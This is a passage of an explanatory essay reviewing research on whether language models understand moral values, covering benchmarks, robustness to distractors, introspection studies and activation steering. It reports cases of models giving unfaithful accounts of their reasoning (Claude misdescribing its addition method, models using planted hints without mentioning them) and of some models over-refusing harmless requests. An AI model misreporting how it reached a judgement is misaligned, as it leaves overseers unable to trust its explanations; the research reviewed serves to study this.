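| Model | Standard cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
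| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The reversal is real for Claude and DeepSeek, but it is smaller than it sounds. Even Claude's lists would still beat the human ones about two times in five. The cause is hard to determine because the new cases differed from the old ones in several ways and the human answers came from different people. The scores only compare models with those people, so better human answers would have lowered every model's score even if the models had done as well as before.

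The philosophers did no better than the public on any task. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help with everyday cases, or perhaps the judges, who were also members of the public, couldn't recognise a better answer. If they couldn't, their preferences are also weak evidence about the models.

Still, the experiment is based on a good idea. In an appendix to the 2025 preprint, Kilov and colleagues explain how writers of standard cases point to what matters. They leave out distracting facts, choose words like "steal" and "lie", and end with a question about what someone should do. Readers also assume that a writer mentions a fact for a reason. The letters case is similar, with little in it besides a promise, a death and a grieving son. In life, you might remember the promise in the middle of a phone call about funeral flowers and other practical matters.

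### Results for newer models

A follow-up paper, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. The 1,000 cases covered five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and four social settings. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, first with the case alone and then with a distraction added, such as irrelevant details, an emotional story or an unrelated chat history.

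To compare the two lists without asking people or another model to mark them, the researchers used software that turns text into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They matched each feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other and averaged the similarities. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match. The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored around 0.61. A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, scored near or below that level in several conditions. The distractions often changed how many features the larger models listed, but apparently not what those features were about.

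That is better than the earlier models' result, though the two studies aren't directly comparable because the second had no human answers. An average can also hide a serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of the original case and, once distracted, repeats nine almost exactly (0.9 each) but omits that someone made the promise under threat. If the closest remaining match for the threat scores 0.6, the average is 0.87, higher than any of the eight models' averages. Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that a model would score perfectly if it gave the same vague list for every case.

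The philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on both studies, has become much more optimistic about models' moral abilities. With Menghang Zhu, he re-examined MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written criteria for a good analysis. Models' answers typically met 60–75% of those criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026) point out in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that nobody had measured how well people would do. When they asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers had, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of the philosophers' points and GPT-5.4 covered 88%.

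Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 identify and rewrite criteria that were too specific, with a second model checking the changes. The rewriting affected 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. They conclude that the original criteria had made the models look worse than they were. This is partly right, since a good analysis needn't follow one philosopher's line of argument. But the new criteria barely distinguish between models. Qwen 3.5 9B, which has only nine billion parameters, scored 89.5, against 89.9 for GPT-5.4. Either small models are already good at this kind of analysis, or the test has become too easy to show which models are good at it.

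### Definitions, wording and repeated tries

A model can also describe a concept correctly and then misuse it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues explain why this matters for testing. A teacher can use a few questions to check whether a pupil understands a rhyme scheme, because pupils misunderstand rhyme schemes in a few familiar ways. If a model misunderstands them in ways that no pupil does, the same questions may miss its mistakes.

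Researchers tested seven models on concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but often failed to recognise examples or produce their own. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, then completed one with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. People sometimes misapply definitions they know too, but few would fail in this way.

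None of those concepts was moral, but other researchers have found a similar gap for values. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review from Lazar's MINT Lab, describes a study that gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about general moral principles and then concrete cases to judge. People's answers to the questionnaire explained 17–38% of the variation in their judgements of the cases, compared with only 1–10% for the models. The review also reports that some of the best models of 2024 gave the same verdict on different wordings of a dilemma only 60–80% of the time.

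The answer format also matters. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) is one of several audits that found models sensitive to details of how researchers ask a question.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, mildly emotional stories before moral questions. A model might read about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, then choose between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories made all four models less likely to choose the better action in such easy cases. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, became over 30% less likely to do so on average. GPT-4.1, the largest model in the study, was affected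 least, and the stories didn't significantly change how it judged other people's behaviour.

Psychologists have reported similar effects in people, who were more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Some of these findings are disputed, but even if they hold, they don't show that people fail to understand why they should help, because a distraction can spoil a judgement even when the ability behind it is intact. The newer models that kept listing the same features despite distractions were given some of the same stories, but their choices of action might still have shifted, since the test only asked them to list features.

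A model that gets a question right once may get it wrong the next time. If it slipped at random 3% of the time, it would get only about 86% of questions right five times in a row. Random slips matter if you rely on the model, but they don't suggest that it has misunderstood anything. It is more worrying if the model always fails a question in one wording and always gets it right in another.

Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), distinguishes three things to check. A consistent model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. A robust one gives the same answer after an irrelevant change. A coherent one gives answers that fit together after relevant changes. He thinks coherence matters most, because we can predict little about what an incoherent model will do in unfamiliar cases from its judgements in familiar ones.

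One test of coherence is monotonicity, which means that a consideration's influence on the verdict never falls as the consideration gets stronger. If the letters could help doctors treat the son, for example, the case for showing them a page should be at least as strong when he has a fatal illness as when he has a mild rash. Lazar and two colleagues built 100 "ladders", each with seven statements that increased some good or bad feature step by step. Models then chose between each statement and 30 unrelated ones, 20 times per pair. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, apparently the share of cases in which their preferences moved in the right direction, while a model with only pretraining scored 10%. Yet the models ordered each ladder's statements correctly about 97% of the time, so they could usually identify the better statement even when their other choices didn't reflect it.

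Some of those failures may be due to chance. If a model really preferred one statement 50% of the time and the next one 55% of the time, the second would still win fewer of its 20 comparisons than the first nearly a third of the time. Lazar also noticed that models were more coherent about topics close to their post-training. He suspects that post-training gives them a stable character that doesn't extend far beyond those topics, but he has not yet tested this.

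### Changing one detail of the letters case

A minimal pair is two cases that are alike except for one feature. For example, in one case you freely promise a friend that you will burn her letters, and in the other she gets the promise by threatening you. Most people would say that the promise made under threat binds you much less, or not at all. Changing the ink in the letters from blue to black wouldn't affect how binding the promise is.

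A model could pass both of those changes by reacting to the word "threatened", so two more changes separate the word from the threat itself. The table shows how two crude imitators would do on all four.

| Change to the story | Should the promise lose force? | Imitator that ignores every change | Imitator that reacts to "threatened" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She used black ink, not blue | No | Right | Right |
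| She threatened to tell your employer about an old conviction unless you promised | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| You refused, so she mentioned your conviction and your employer's phone number, then asked again | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| A neighbour once threatened her over a fence | No | Right | Wrong |

A system that tracks whether someone forced you to promise gets all four right. The third change is the hardest because the system has to recognise blackmail without seeing the word.

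The tester should also ask how strongly the promise itself counts, before and after the change, and not just whether to burn the letters. Even if the promise doesn't bind you, your friend's privacy may be a good reason to burn them, so a model that recommends burning them in every version may still understand the case. People don't completely agree about how strongly the promise counts. Thomas Hobbes thought that a promise made out of fear could be binding, at least where there is no government to enforce agreements. A model that consistently took his view would fail two of the four items without being an imitator. Testers can reduce this problem by trying the items on people first and by using several values that people broadly agree on.

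Lazar describes an experiment with a similar design that asked models for help getting around rules. In some cases the rules were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and helping would harm nobody. In others, refusing was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case. Grok often helped when it should have refused, while Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better. Lazar attributes the GPT models' results to their post-training, not a lack of ability. If he is right, those models might still be able to explain correctly which rules deserve obedience, and the test would have understated what they understand.

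### What a pass is worth

Even a well-designed item may reveal very little. Suppose a model either understands promises or imitates people who do. Before the test, you have some estimate of the odds that it understands. When it passes an item, the rule for updating those odds is

odds after = odds before × (chance that an understander passes ÷ chance that an imitator passes).

If 95% of systems that understand values and 90% of systems that only imitate understanding pass a test, a pass is about 1.06 times as likely from a system that understands (0.95 ÷ 0.90). A pass should therefore raise a 50% estimate that a system understands to only about 51%. Most questions about a familiar dilemma probably provide similarly weak evidence.

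If 85% of understanders but only 50% of imitators pass a harder item, one pass multiplies the odds that the model understands by 1.7, and ten passes multiply them by 1.7¹⁰, or about 200. After ten passes, someone who began with even odds should be more than 99% confident that the model understands, and a sceptic who began at 100 to 1 against should be at about 2 to 1 in favour. Ten passes on the easy item multiply the odds by only 1.7, the same as one pass on the harder item.

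On the harder items, a failure changes the odds that a model understands more than a pass does. A model that understands fails 15% of the time and one that imitates fails 50% of the time, so each failure multiplies the odds by 0.3. Eight passes and two failures still raise the odds about sixfold. Seven passes and three failures hardly change them, and six passes and four failures cut them to about a fifth. A tester who reports only the successes, as some of the early ape-language researchers did, can make evidence against understanding look like evidence for it.

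The calculation assumes that the items are independent, meaning that once you know whether the system is an understander or an imitator, knowing its result on one item doesn't help you predict its result on another. Ten stories about promises made under threat would break this assumption, because an imitator that had learned one rule about threats could pass them all. In the worst case, ten such passes provide no more evidence than one, and multiply the odds by 1.7 instead of 200. Testers can get closer to independence by varying the value, the setting and the kind of change, for example by following a story about a promise with one about a wage dispute and then one about a betrayed secret.

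The pass rates are also guesses, since nobody has a group of language models already known to understand values. Researchers could estimate the first rate by testing people, and the second by building imitators, such as a program that reacts to keywords or a small network trained on verdicts without the reasons. But a large model might imitate far better than these, especially if the test or similar ones had appeared in its training text. If imitators could pass each item 80% of the time instead of 50%, ten passes out of ten would less than double the odds that a model understands values.

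## The reasons models give for their moral judgements

On Hills's account, someone who understands a verdict can explain it in their own words, and language models do this fluently. If you ask one why you should burn your friend's letters, it will probably cite your promise to burn them.

But "why?" can be a request for a justification for burning the letters or for an explanation of what led the model to recommend it. The model's answer might be a good justification and still be a false explanation. Hills's list of abilities concerns only the justification, but the cause matters too, because a model that reached its verdict from an irrelevant cue and then gave the right reason would be an imitator.

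### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The difference is easiest to see in arithmetic, where nobody disputes the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it adds 36 and 59, and finds two parallel paths. One estimates the total as somewhere near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

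The researchers then asked Claude how it had done the sum. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers found that Claude had used a different method.

Claude, like the network that added on a circle, used an unusual method that worked. Claude could also explain how it added, which the network could not, but its explanation described a different method from the one it used. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned the two skills separately, learning to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written but having to find its own way to do them internally. Training didn't require the explanation to match the method.

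Claude's answer misdescribes how it added 36 and 59, but it correctly explains why they make 95, and a pupil who gave it would get full marks. So a false report about a method doesn't show that the speaker fails to understand the subject.

Sometimes the written steps do match the computation. When Claude found the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it working out the square root of 64, as it said. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. Their method captures only part of what the network computes, so they may have missed it. Given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and chose steps that would lead to the hinted number.

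Something similar could easily happen with moral questions. If you tell a model you are inclined to give the son the letters, it might start from your opinion and build an argument for it. Van Duijn and colleagues report that when researchers planted hints in prompts, models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning in only a minority of cases. Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning weaker evidence of how they reach their answers.

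### Scoring reasons on Kohlberg's stages

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked whether models reason morally or only sound as if they do. They used a scheme that the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began developing in the 1950s. Kohlberg gave people dilemmas such as Heinz's and was more interested in why they chose as they did than in what they chose. He sorted their reasons into six stages and thought that people move through them in order, with few reaching the last.

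The researchers gave 13 models six dilemmas: the Heinz dilemma, the trolley problem, a lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food, and a broken promise. They asked each question plainly, then with instructions to reason step by step, and then with instructions to answer as a moral philosopher. Three language models judged the stage of each of more than 600 answers. The table illustrates the stages with the letters case and gives the paper's figures for models and people.

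| Stage | What the reason appeals to | Example | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment | You'll be in trouble if anyone finds out you broke your word | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | If you keep promises, people will do you favours | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | A good friend would do as she asked | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | Rules and social order | Society depends on people keeping their promises | 10% | about 50% |
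| 5 | Rights and fair agreements | They were her letters, and you freely agreed to burn them | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | Universal principles | Anyone should honour a person's trust, even if she will never know | 31% | about 5% |

All 13 models averaged between 5.00 and 6.00, including Ministral 8B, the smallest. The averages for the six dilemmas ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61. Some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage justifications for choices that Kasat and colleagues associated with lower stages, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling". They suggest that post-training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. They call this "moral ventriloquism".

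They may be right, but their scoring method can't show it. Post-training rewards replies that appeal to rights and dignity, and the method assigns a high stage to the same appeals. A model would therefore score well whether or not it understood anything, a circularity the paper acknowledges. The judges had similar post-training, so their agreement does little to show that their scores are accurate, and no humans checked those scores.

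The comparison with people is also doubtful. The paper assumes that a model with real moral reasoning would resemble most adults and cluster at stage 4, but many moral philosophers would fail that test. A model also needn't pass through the lower stages to reach the higher ones, unless the human route is the only one, which is the question in dispute. The paper takes its human baseline partly from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare, and those choices don't reveal anyone's Kohlberg stage.

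Kasat and colleagues treat the similar scores across dilemmas as a sign that models ignore the details of each problem. But two answers can belong to the same stage and give different reasons, and the models' choices varied between dilemmas. The models nearly always chose to break the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly always chose to follow it in the doctor dilemma. Their choices were more mixed in the Heinz and lifeboat dilemmas.

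Decoupling would be better evidence if the researchers had measured it well. They counted breaking the rule as the principled choice, but someone can also follow a rule on principle. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape from prison because he thinks he has agreed to obey the city's laws. His stage 5 reasoning is consistent with his choice to obey the law.

The paper's figures don't entirely agree either. The overall results put 10% of answers at stage 4, but the results for each model show stage 4 answers from only two models, making up about 11% of each one's answers. That would be less than 2% of all answers.

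Kohlberg developed his scheme from interviews with boys, and the psychologist Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that it ranked reasons about care and relationships too low. Others pointed out that the higher stages were rare outside educated, urban societies, so the scheme might partly measure how people in those societies talk. Kohlberg eventually dropped stage 6 from his scoring manual because he found so few clear examples of it.

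The study does show that models easily produce high-minded reasons. If nearly every model gives them, finding them in a particular model is little evidence that it understands values. Kasat and colleagues propose a better test, in which the impressive-sounding answer is wrong, so that a model that has learned only the moral vocabulary would tend to choose it.

### Asking models about planted thoughts

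To find out whether models can ever report accurately on their own workings, researchers need to know what the right report would be. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by planting a "thought" in the model. To plant "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread, subtracted its average activations for other words, and added the difference to its activations while it answered a new question. Lindsey tested whether the model could detect a planted thought and, if so, identify what it was about.

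At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the planted thought about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to detect anything. It did best with abstract words such as "justice" and "betrayal".

Lindsey sets four conditions for calling this introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model mustn't have inferred that state by reading its own earlier words. The model must also recognise the state in some way before reporting it. Otherwise, a model pushed to say "bread" might say "I'm thinking about bread" without having recognised any such thought. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition.

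Later work suggests that detecting a planted thought and identifying it are different abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts. At the layer where detection worked best, a large Qwen model detected a planted thought 54% of the time, but it named the right concept in at most 14% of trials at any layer. Of its wrong answers, 75% were "apple". The model seems to have detected that something was odd and then guessed what it was.

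The model may not even have noticed that the oddity was internal. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) left some models' activations alone and instead told them in the prompt that they were obsessed with a certain topic. Models that had passed Lindsey's test often reported this as a planted thought too. They couldn't tell a planted thought from a manipulated prompt even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer.

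The results also depend heavily on how models have learned to talk about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in one model to a circuit that makes the model answer "no" unless earlier parts of the network suppress the circuit. Weakening the model's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 11% to 64% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) showed a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, and this alone raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% with hardly any more false alarms. So a model's denial that anything influenced it is poor evidence that nothing did.

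The newest experiments seem to conflict. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports over 78,000 measurements on eight fairly small models, and none did better than chance at reporting whether someone had altered its computation. A probe could detect the alteration from the activations, with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, so the information was present but the models' answers didn't reflect it. One model always gave the same answer, but its stated confidence fell after an alteration.

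Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, got much better results by asking a different question. They altered a model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked it which one. A model with no post-training chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, but only 37.7% of the time when the researchers made the change a few layers later. A probe could also find the altered sentence fairly often in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. The alteration leaves an obvious trace, and a model could report it without any wider ability to inspect its own reasoning.

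*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) may report the most relevant result for moral judgement. The researchers planted a representation of pain that changed what models did. A model could learn to name this state without error if trained to, but without that training its reports barely differed from those in the control conditions. This kind of failure would be worrying in a moral adviser, because a consideration could influence its recommendation without appearing in its explanation.

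This might change as models improve. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that accurate self-reports appeared long after good decisions did during training, and quite suddenly. But a model could detect that "betrayal" is unusually active without being able to tell that this changed its verdict about the letters.

### How people explain themselves

To judge these failures fairly, we need to compare models with people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence suggesting that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but explained their choice by the quality of the material. When the experimenters asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all said no.

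Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices largely by drawing on shared ideas about what usually causes such choices. A shopper knows that quality is an accepted reason for choosing stockings, much as Claude knows that carrying the 1 is an accepted way to add. Other psychologists thought this view too pessimistic. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts it with the work of Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended verbal reports as a rich source of data, particularly when people say what they are thinking during a task.

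People's moral reasons can be just as unreliable. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told students about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say this was wrong, but, as *Stranger than Fiction* explains, they struggle to say why. Some predict psychological harm, although the story rules it out. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding" and took it to show that intuition usually comes first and reasons later. If so, Kohlberg was studying how people justify their judgements rather than what produces them.

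The students may have had better reasons than Haidt allowed. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* mentions doubts about whether people really believe the siblings' act was harmless, and you can reasonably object to a risk that happened to turn out well. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* offers another explanation, that people learn incest is wrong without hearing much discussion of why. In that respect they resemble Eleanor, who had reached a judgement about meat but had little to say about fish.

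Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, got people to defend opinions they had just rejected. Participants rated their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. A hidden strip of paper then peeled away and reversed two of the statements, so that the participants' ratings now expressed the opposite opinion. When the researchers asked them to discuss their answers, 69% missed at least one change, and many argued coherently for the reversed view.

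Lindsey tried a similar trick on Claude by inserting an out-of-place word, "bread", into its side of a conversation. When asked about the word, Claude tended to call it an accident. But if Lindsey also planted "bread" in Claude's earlier activations, Claude tended to say it had meant the word. Claude was apparently checking something about its earlier state, which Hall's participants failed to do. Claude's task was easier, though, because an out-of-place word is easier to notice than a reversed opinion.

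We don't conclude from such experiments that people don't understand morality, because we have plenty of other evidence that they do, including how they handle new cases and what they notice without prompting. A model's explanations need the same kind of supporting evidence.

### Testing an explanation by changing the case

One way to get that support is to treat an explanation as a prediction. Suppose a model says you should burn the letters because your friend never released you from your promise. A tester can start a new conversation in which she did release you. If the model no longer treats the promise as binding, its explanation fits the way it judges, even if it describes the network no better than Claude's account of carrying the 1 does.

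The tester should also change details that the model didn't mention. If the promise stops affecting the verdict whenever the son is rude, the model's explanation is incomplete. The tester could also ask the model to predict its own verdicts on all these versions before it sees them. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. These predictions are easier to check than claims about what happened inside the model.

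An explanation can also be useful when it doesn't reveal how the model reached its judgement. If the explanation is that your friend was relying on you, you can check whether that's true without knowing how the model produced it. A model that regularly identifies the reason that matters in unfamiliar cases, and rejects a tempting bad one, has shown part of what Hills means by understanding. But it may not act on that reason when it has a task to finish.

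When a language model gives its reasons before its verdict, the reasons can affect the verdict as well as justify it, because the model generates each word based on the words before it. A tester can check this by altering the written reasons partway through, for instance by changing "she never released you" to "she released you last week", and letting the model finish. If the model still concludes that the promise binds you, its verdict didn't depend on the reason the tester changed.

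## Moral concepts inside language models

Besides altering a model's written reasons, researchers can alter the activations it computes while producing an answer, but first they have to find out what those activations represent. The network that learned to add on a circle was small enough for researchers to work out its whole method, but a language model has billions of weights. So they usually pick one concept, such as care or fairness, and look for activations that represent it.

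### Finding a direction for a concept

Most of these methods assume that a network represents a concept as a direction, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. An activation is a list of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains that the further the point lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly the network represents that concept.

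Suppose each activation had only two numbers. To find a direction for care, a researcher gives the model two sentences about cruelty and two about harmless breaches of convention.

| Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| A girl laughs at a boy who forgot his lines | (5, 4) |
| A man kicks a limping dog | (7, 6) |
| A guest eats soup with a fork | (2, 2) |
| A woman sings in a quiet lift | (4, 0) |

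The simplest method has four steps:

1. Average each group. The cruel sentences average (6, 5) and the others average (3, 1).
2. Subtract one average from the other, which gives (3, 4).
3. Divide by the length of the result, which is 5. The direction is (0.6, 0.8).
4. Project new activations onto the direction, by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up. If "A nurse ignores a patient's cries" produces (5, 5), it scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.

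The two groups average 7.6 and 2.6, so a score of 7 puts the sentence about the nurse with the cruel sentences. If "A man whistles on the bus" produces (2, 1), it scores only 2.

A linear probe instead finds a direction by training. It scores an activation **x** as **w** · **x** + *b*, where **w** is a list of weights and *b* is a single number. Training adjusts both until the score is positive for cruel sentences and negative for the others. In this example, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and a *b* of −5.1 would work, because 5.1 is halfway between 2.6 and 7.6. On real activations, the two methods usually give related but different directions.

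Steering adds a multiple of the direction to an activation, changing **h** to **h** + α**v**, where **h** is the activation, **v** the direction and α the strength. Adding five times (0.6, 0.8) to the whistling man's (2, 1) gives (5, 5), so the later layers would receive the same activation as from the sentence about the nurse. Researchers can also remove a direction. Subtracting seven times (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero. If the model's answers stay the same after the removal, they didn't depend much on the direction.

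A direction captures whatever differs between the two groups of sentences. Both victims in the table are weaker than the person who hurts them, so the direction might partly represent the victim's weakness. Researchers try to avoid this by using many varied sentences, but they can't rule out every unintended difference.

These methods also find only the concepts the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no list of concepts, is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large stock of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. The stock is large because a layer seems to store far more concepts than it has numbers, using directions that are nearly at right angles, so each number plays a part in many concepts. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to identify what they have in common.

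Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said it was the bridge. Researchers still disagree about how reliably sparse autoencoders find the features a model actually uses.

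### Moral foundations in 14 models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* uses all of these methods except trained probes to look for moral foundations, a scheme from psychology that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It studies seven base models, which have had only pretraining, and the post-trained version of each. The 14 models range from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

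The researchers collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation and about 200 more about breaches of convention. GPT-5-mini wrote most of them and experts checked them. The researchers then computed a direction for each foundation at every layer of the model being studied, and projected Reddit posts onto these directions. People had already labelled the posts by foundation, but the model saw only the text.

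Each of the five directions separated the matching posts from non-moral ones in all seven base models. Nobody had taught these models the five foundations, so they must have learned something correlated with them from ordinary text. But the separation was weak. In the typical base model, a post about authority outscored a non-moral post about 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty about 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even these figures come from the layer that separated the posts best. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, non-moral posts scored higher than moral ones in about a third of the layers.

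Post-training had no consistent effect. It made the care foundation much easier to detect in Llama 3.1 8B but made all five foundations harder to detect in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers conclude that pretraining creates these directions and that post-training only rearranges them.

They also take the separate directions as support for the theory that morality has several dimensions, rather than the theory that it is all about harm. This is a bigger step, because a model would also have separate directions for texts about hospitals and texts about armies, so separate directions for care and authority needn't reflect separate moral principles.

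To test whether the directions affect what models do, the researchers added them to the activations while the models rated a questionnaire's statements about values from 1 to 5. They calculated each rating from the probabilities the model gave to the five numbers. They tried seven strengths, from −20% to +20% of an activation's usual size. A combination of model and foundation passed if the ratings rose with the strength and a straight line accounted for at least 90% of the variation. Of the 70 combinations, 68 passed.

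That is less impressive than it sounds, because a combination passed if any one of the model's layers met the standard. Almost any smooth system also responds to a small push in a roughly straight line. The fact that the ratings rose, and by how much, is more informative. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest push would raise a rating by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. The push hardly changed the model's score on a test of general knowledge, so it hadn't simply impaired the model overall.

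All of these results come from answers to a questionnaire. The researchers didn't test whether steering a model towards care changed how it judged a dilemma or explained a verdict. Even in people, such answers are better evidence of caring than of understanding, and it is unclear whether a model's answers are evidence of either.

The researchers also tried two other sets of questions. Pushing a model away from authority and towards care should raise its ratings of values such as benevolence and lower its ratings of tradition and conformity. The ratings moved as expected in 76% of cases, although some of the six measures overlap. Stated political views moved in the expected direction in only four of the 14 models.

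The researchers used sparse autoencoders for four of the models to find the ten features closest to each foundation's direction. In 17 of 20 comparisons, adding these ten features had a larger effect than adding the whole direction. The features also suggest what the directions contain. One "care" feature in Llama responds to descriptions of extreme suffering, which fits. But one "authority" feature responds to mentions of assistants, as in "assistant professor", and one "sanctity" feature responds to texts about health and how the body breaks down drugs. A model needs such features to follow a text about a university or a hospital, but they have little to do with why anyone should obey an authority.

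### Six probes in three small models

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied how the directions for the moral foundations relate to one another. They would all be the same if the model only detected that a text was about morality, and at right angles if it stored each foundation separately. Reblitz-Richardson treats anything in between as a sign that the model represents the foundations as different but related, and calls this a precondition for moral reasoning.

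Researchers usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes, one for each of the five foundations and one for liberty, on three small base models. Each probe learned to tell sentences about one foundation from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. In the main model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the mean cosine between the six probes' directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. For six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammar and sentiment, it was 0.013, almost exactly a right angle.

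So the moral directions share something that the method didn't create, but it may not be moral. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also more upsetting than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study didn't test whether emotional charge explains the overlap. Sentiment was the only emotional concept among the six non-moral ones, so the comparison can't show what six emotional concepts would have in common.

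The overlap also depends on the choice of neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six kinds of non-moral text with a single shared set of neutral sentences, the mean cosine was 0.53, twice the figure for moral text. The main comparison avoided this problem by pairing each sentence with its own neutral sentence.

Psychologists often put care, fairness and liberty in one group, because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another, because they hold groups together. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping. There are ten ways to divide the six moral foundations into two groups of three, and the predicted division ranked no higher than fourth at any layer of the main model. But even first place would not have been statistically significant, because it would happen by chance one time in ten and the usual standard is one in twenty.

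In a second check, without probes, Reblitz-Richardson used a program to cluster the activations for moral sentences without giving it any information about the foundations. The clusters barely matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A probe can find the foundations because it is trained to look for them, but they aren't the main way the activations differ.

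### Dilemmas and the trouble with small datasets

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on short dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse breaking protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. If the model represented this dilemma only as care plus authority, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane containing those two foundations' directions. On average, only about 12% of a dilemma's direction, measured by squared length, lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4.4% for planes of two unrelated foundations. The paper suggests that most of the remaining 88% represents the conflict itself.

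A more mundane explanation is that the texts differed in style. The dilemmas are little stories, whereas the sentences about single foundations are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson found that style accounted for much of the distance between them. The probes also learned from only 32 pairs of sentences for each foundation and 16 for each dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote nearly all of these examples, so they may share habits of phrasing that human writing about morality lacks.

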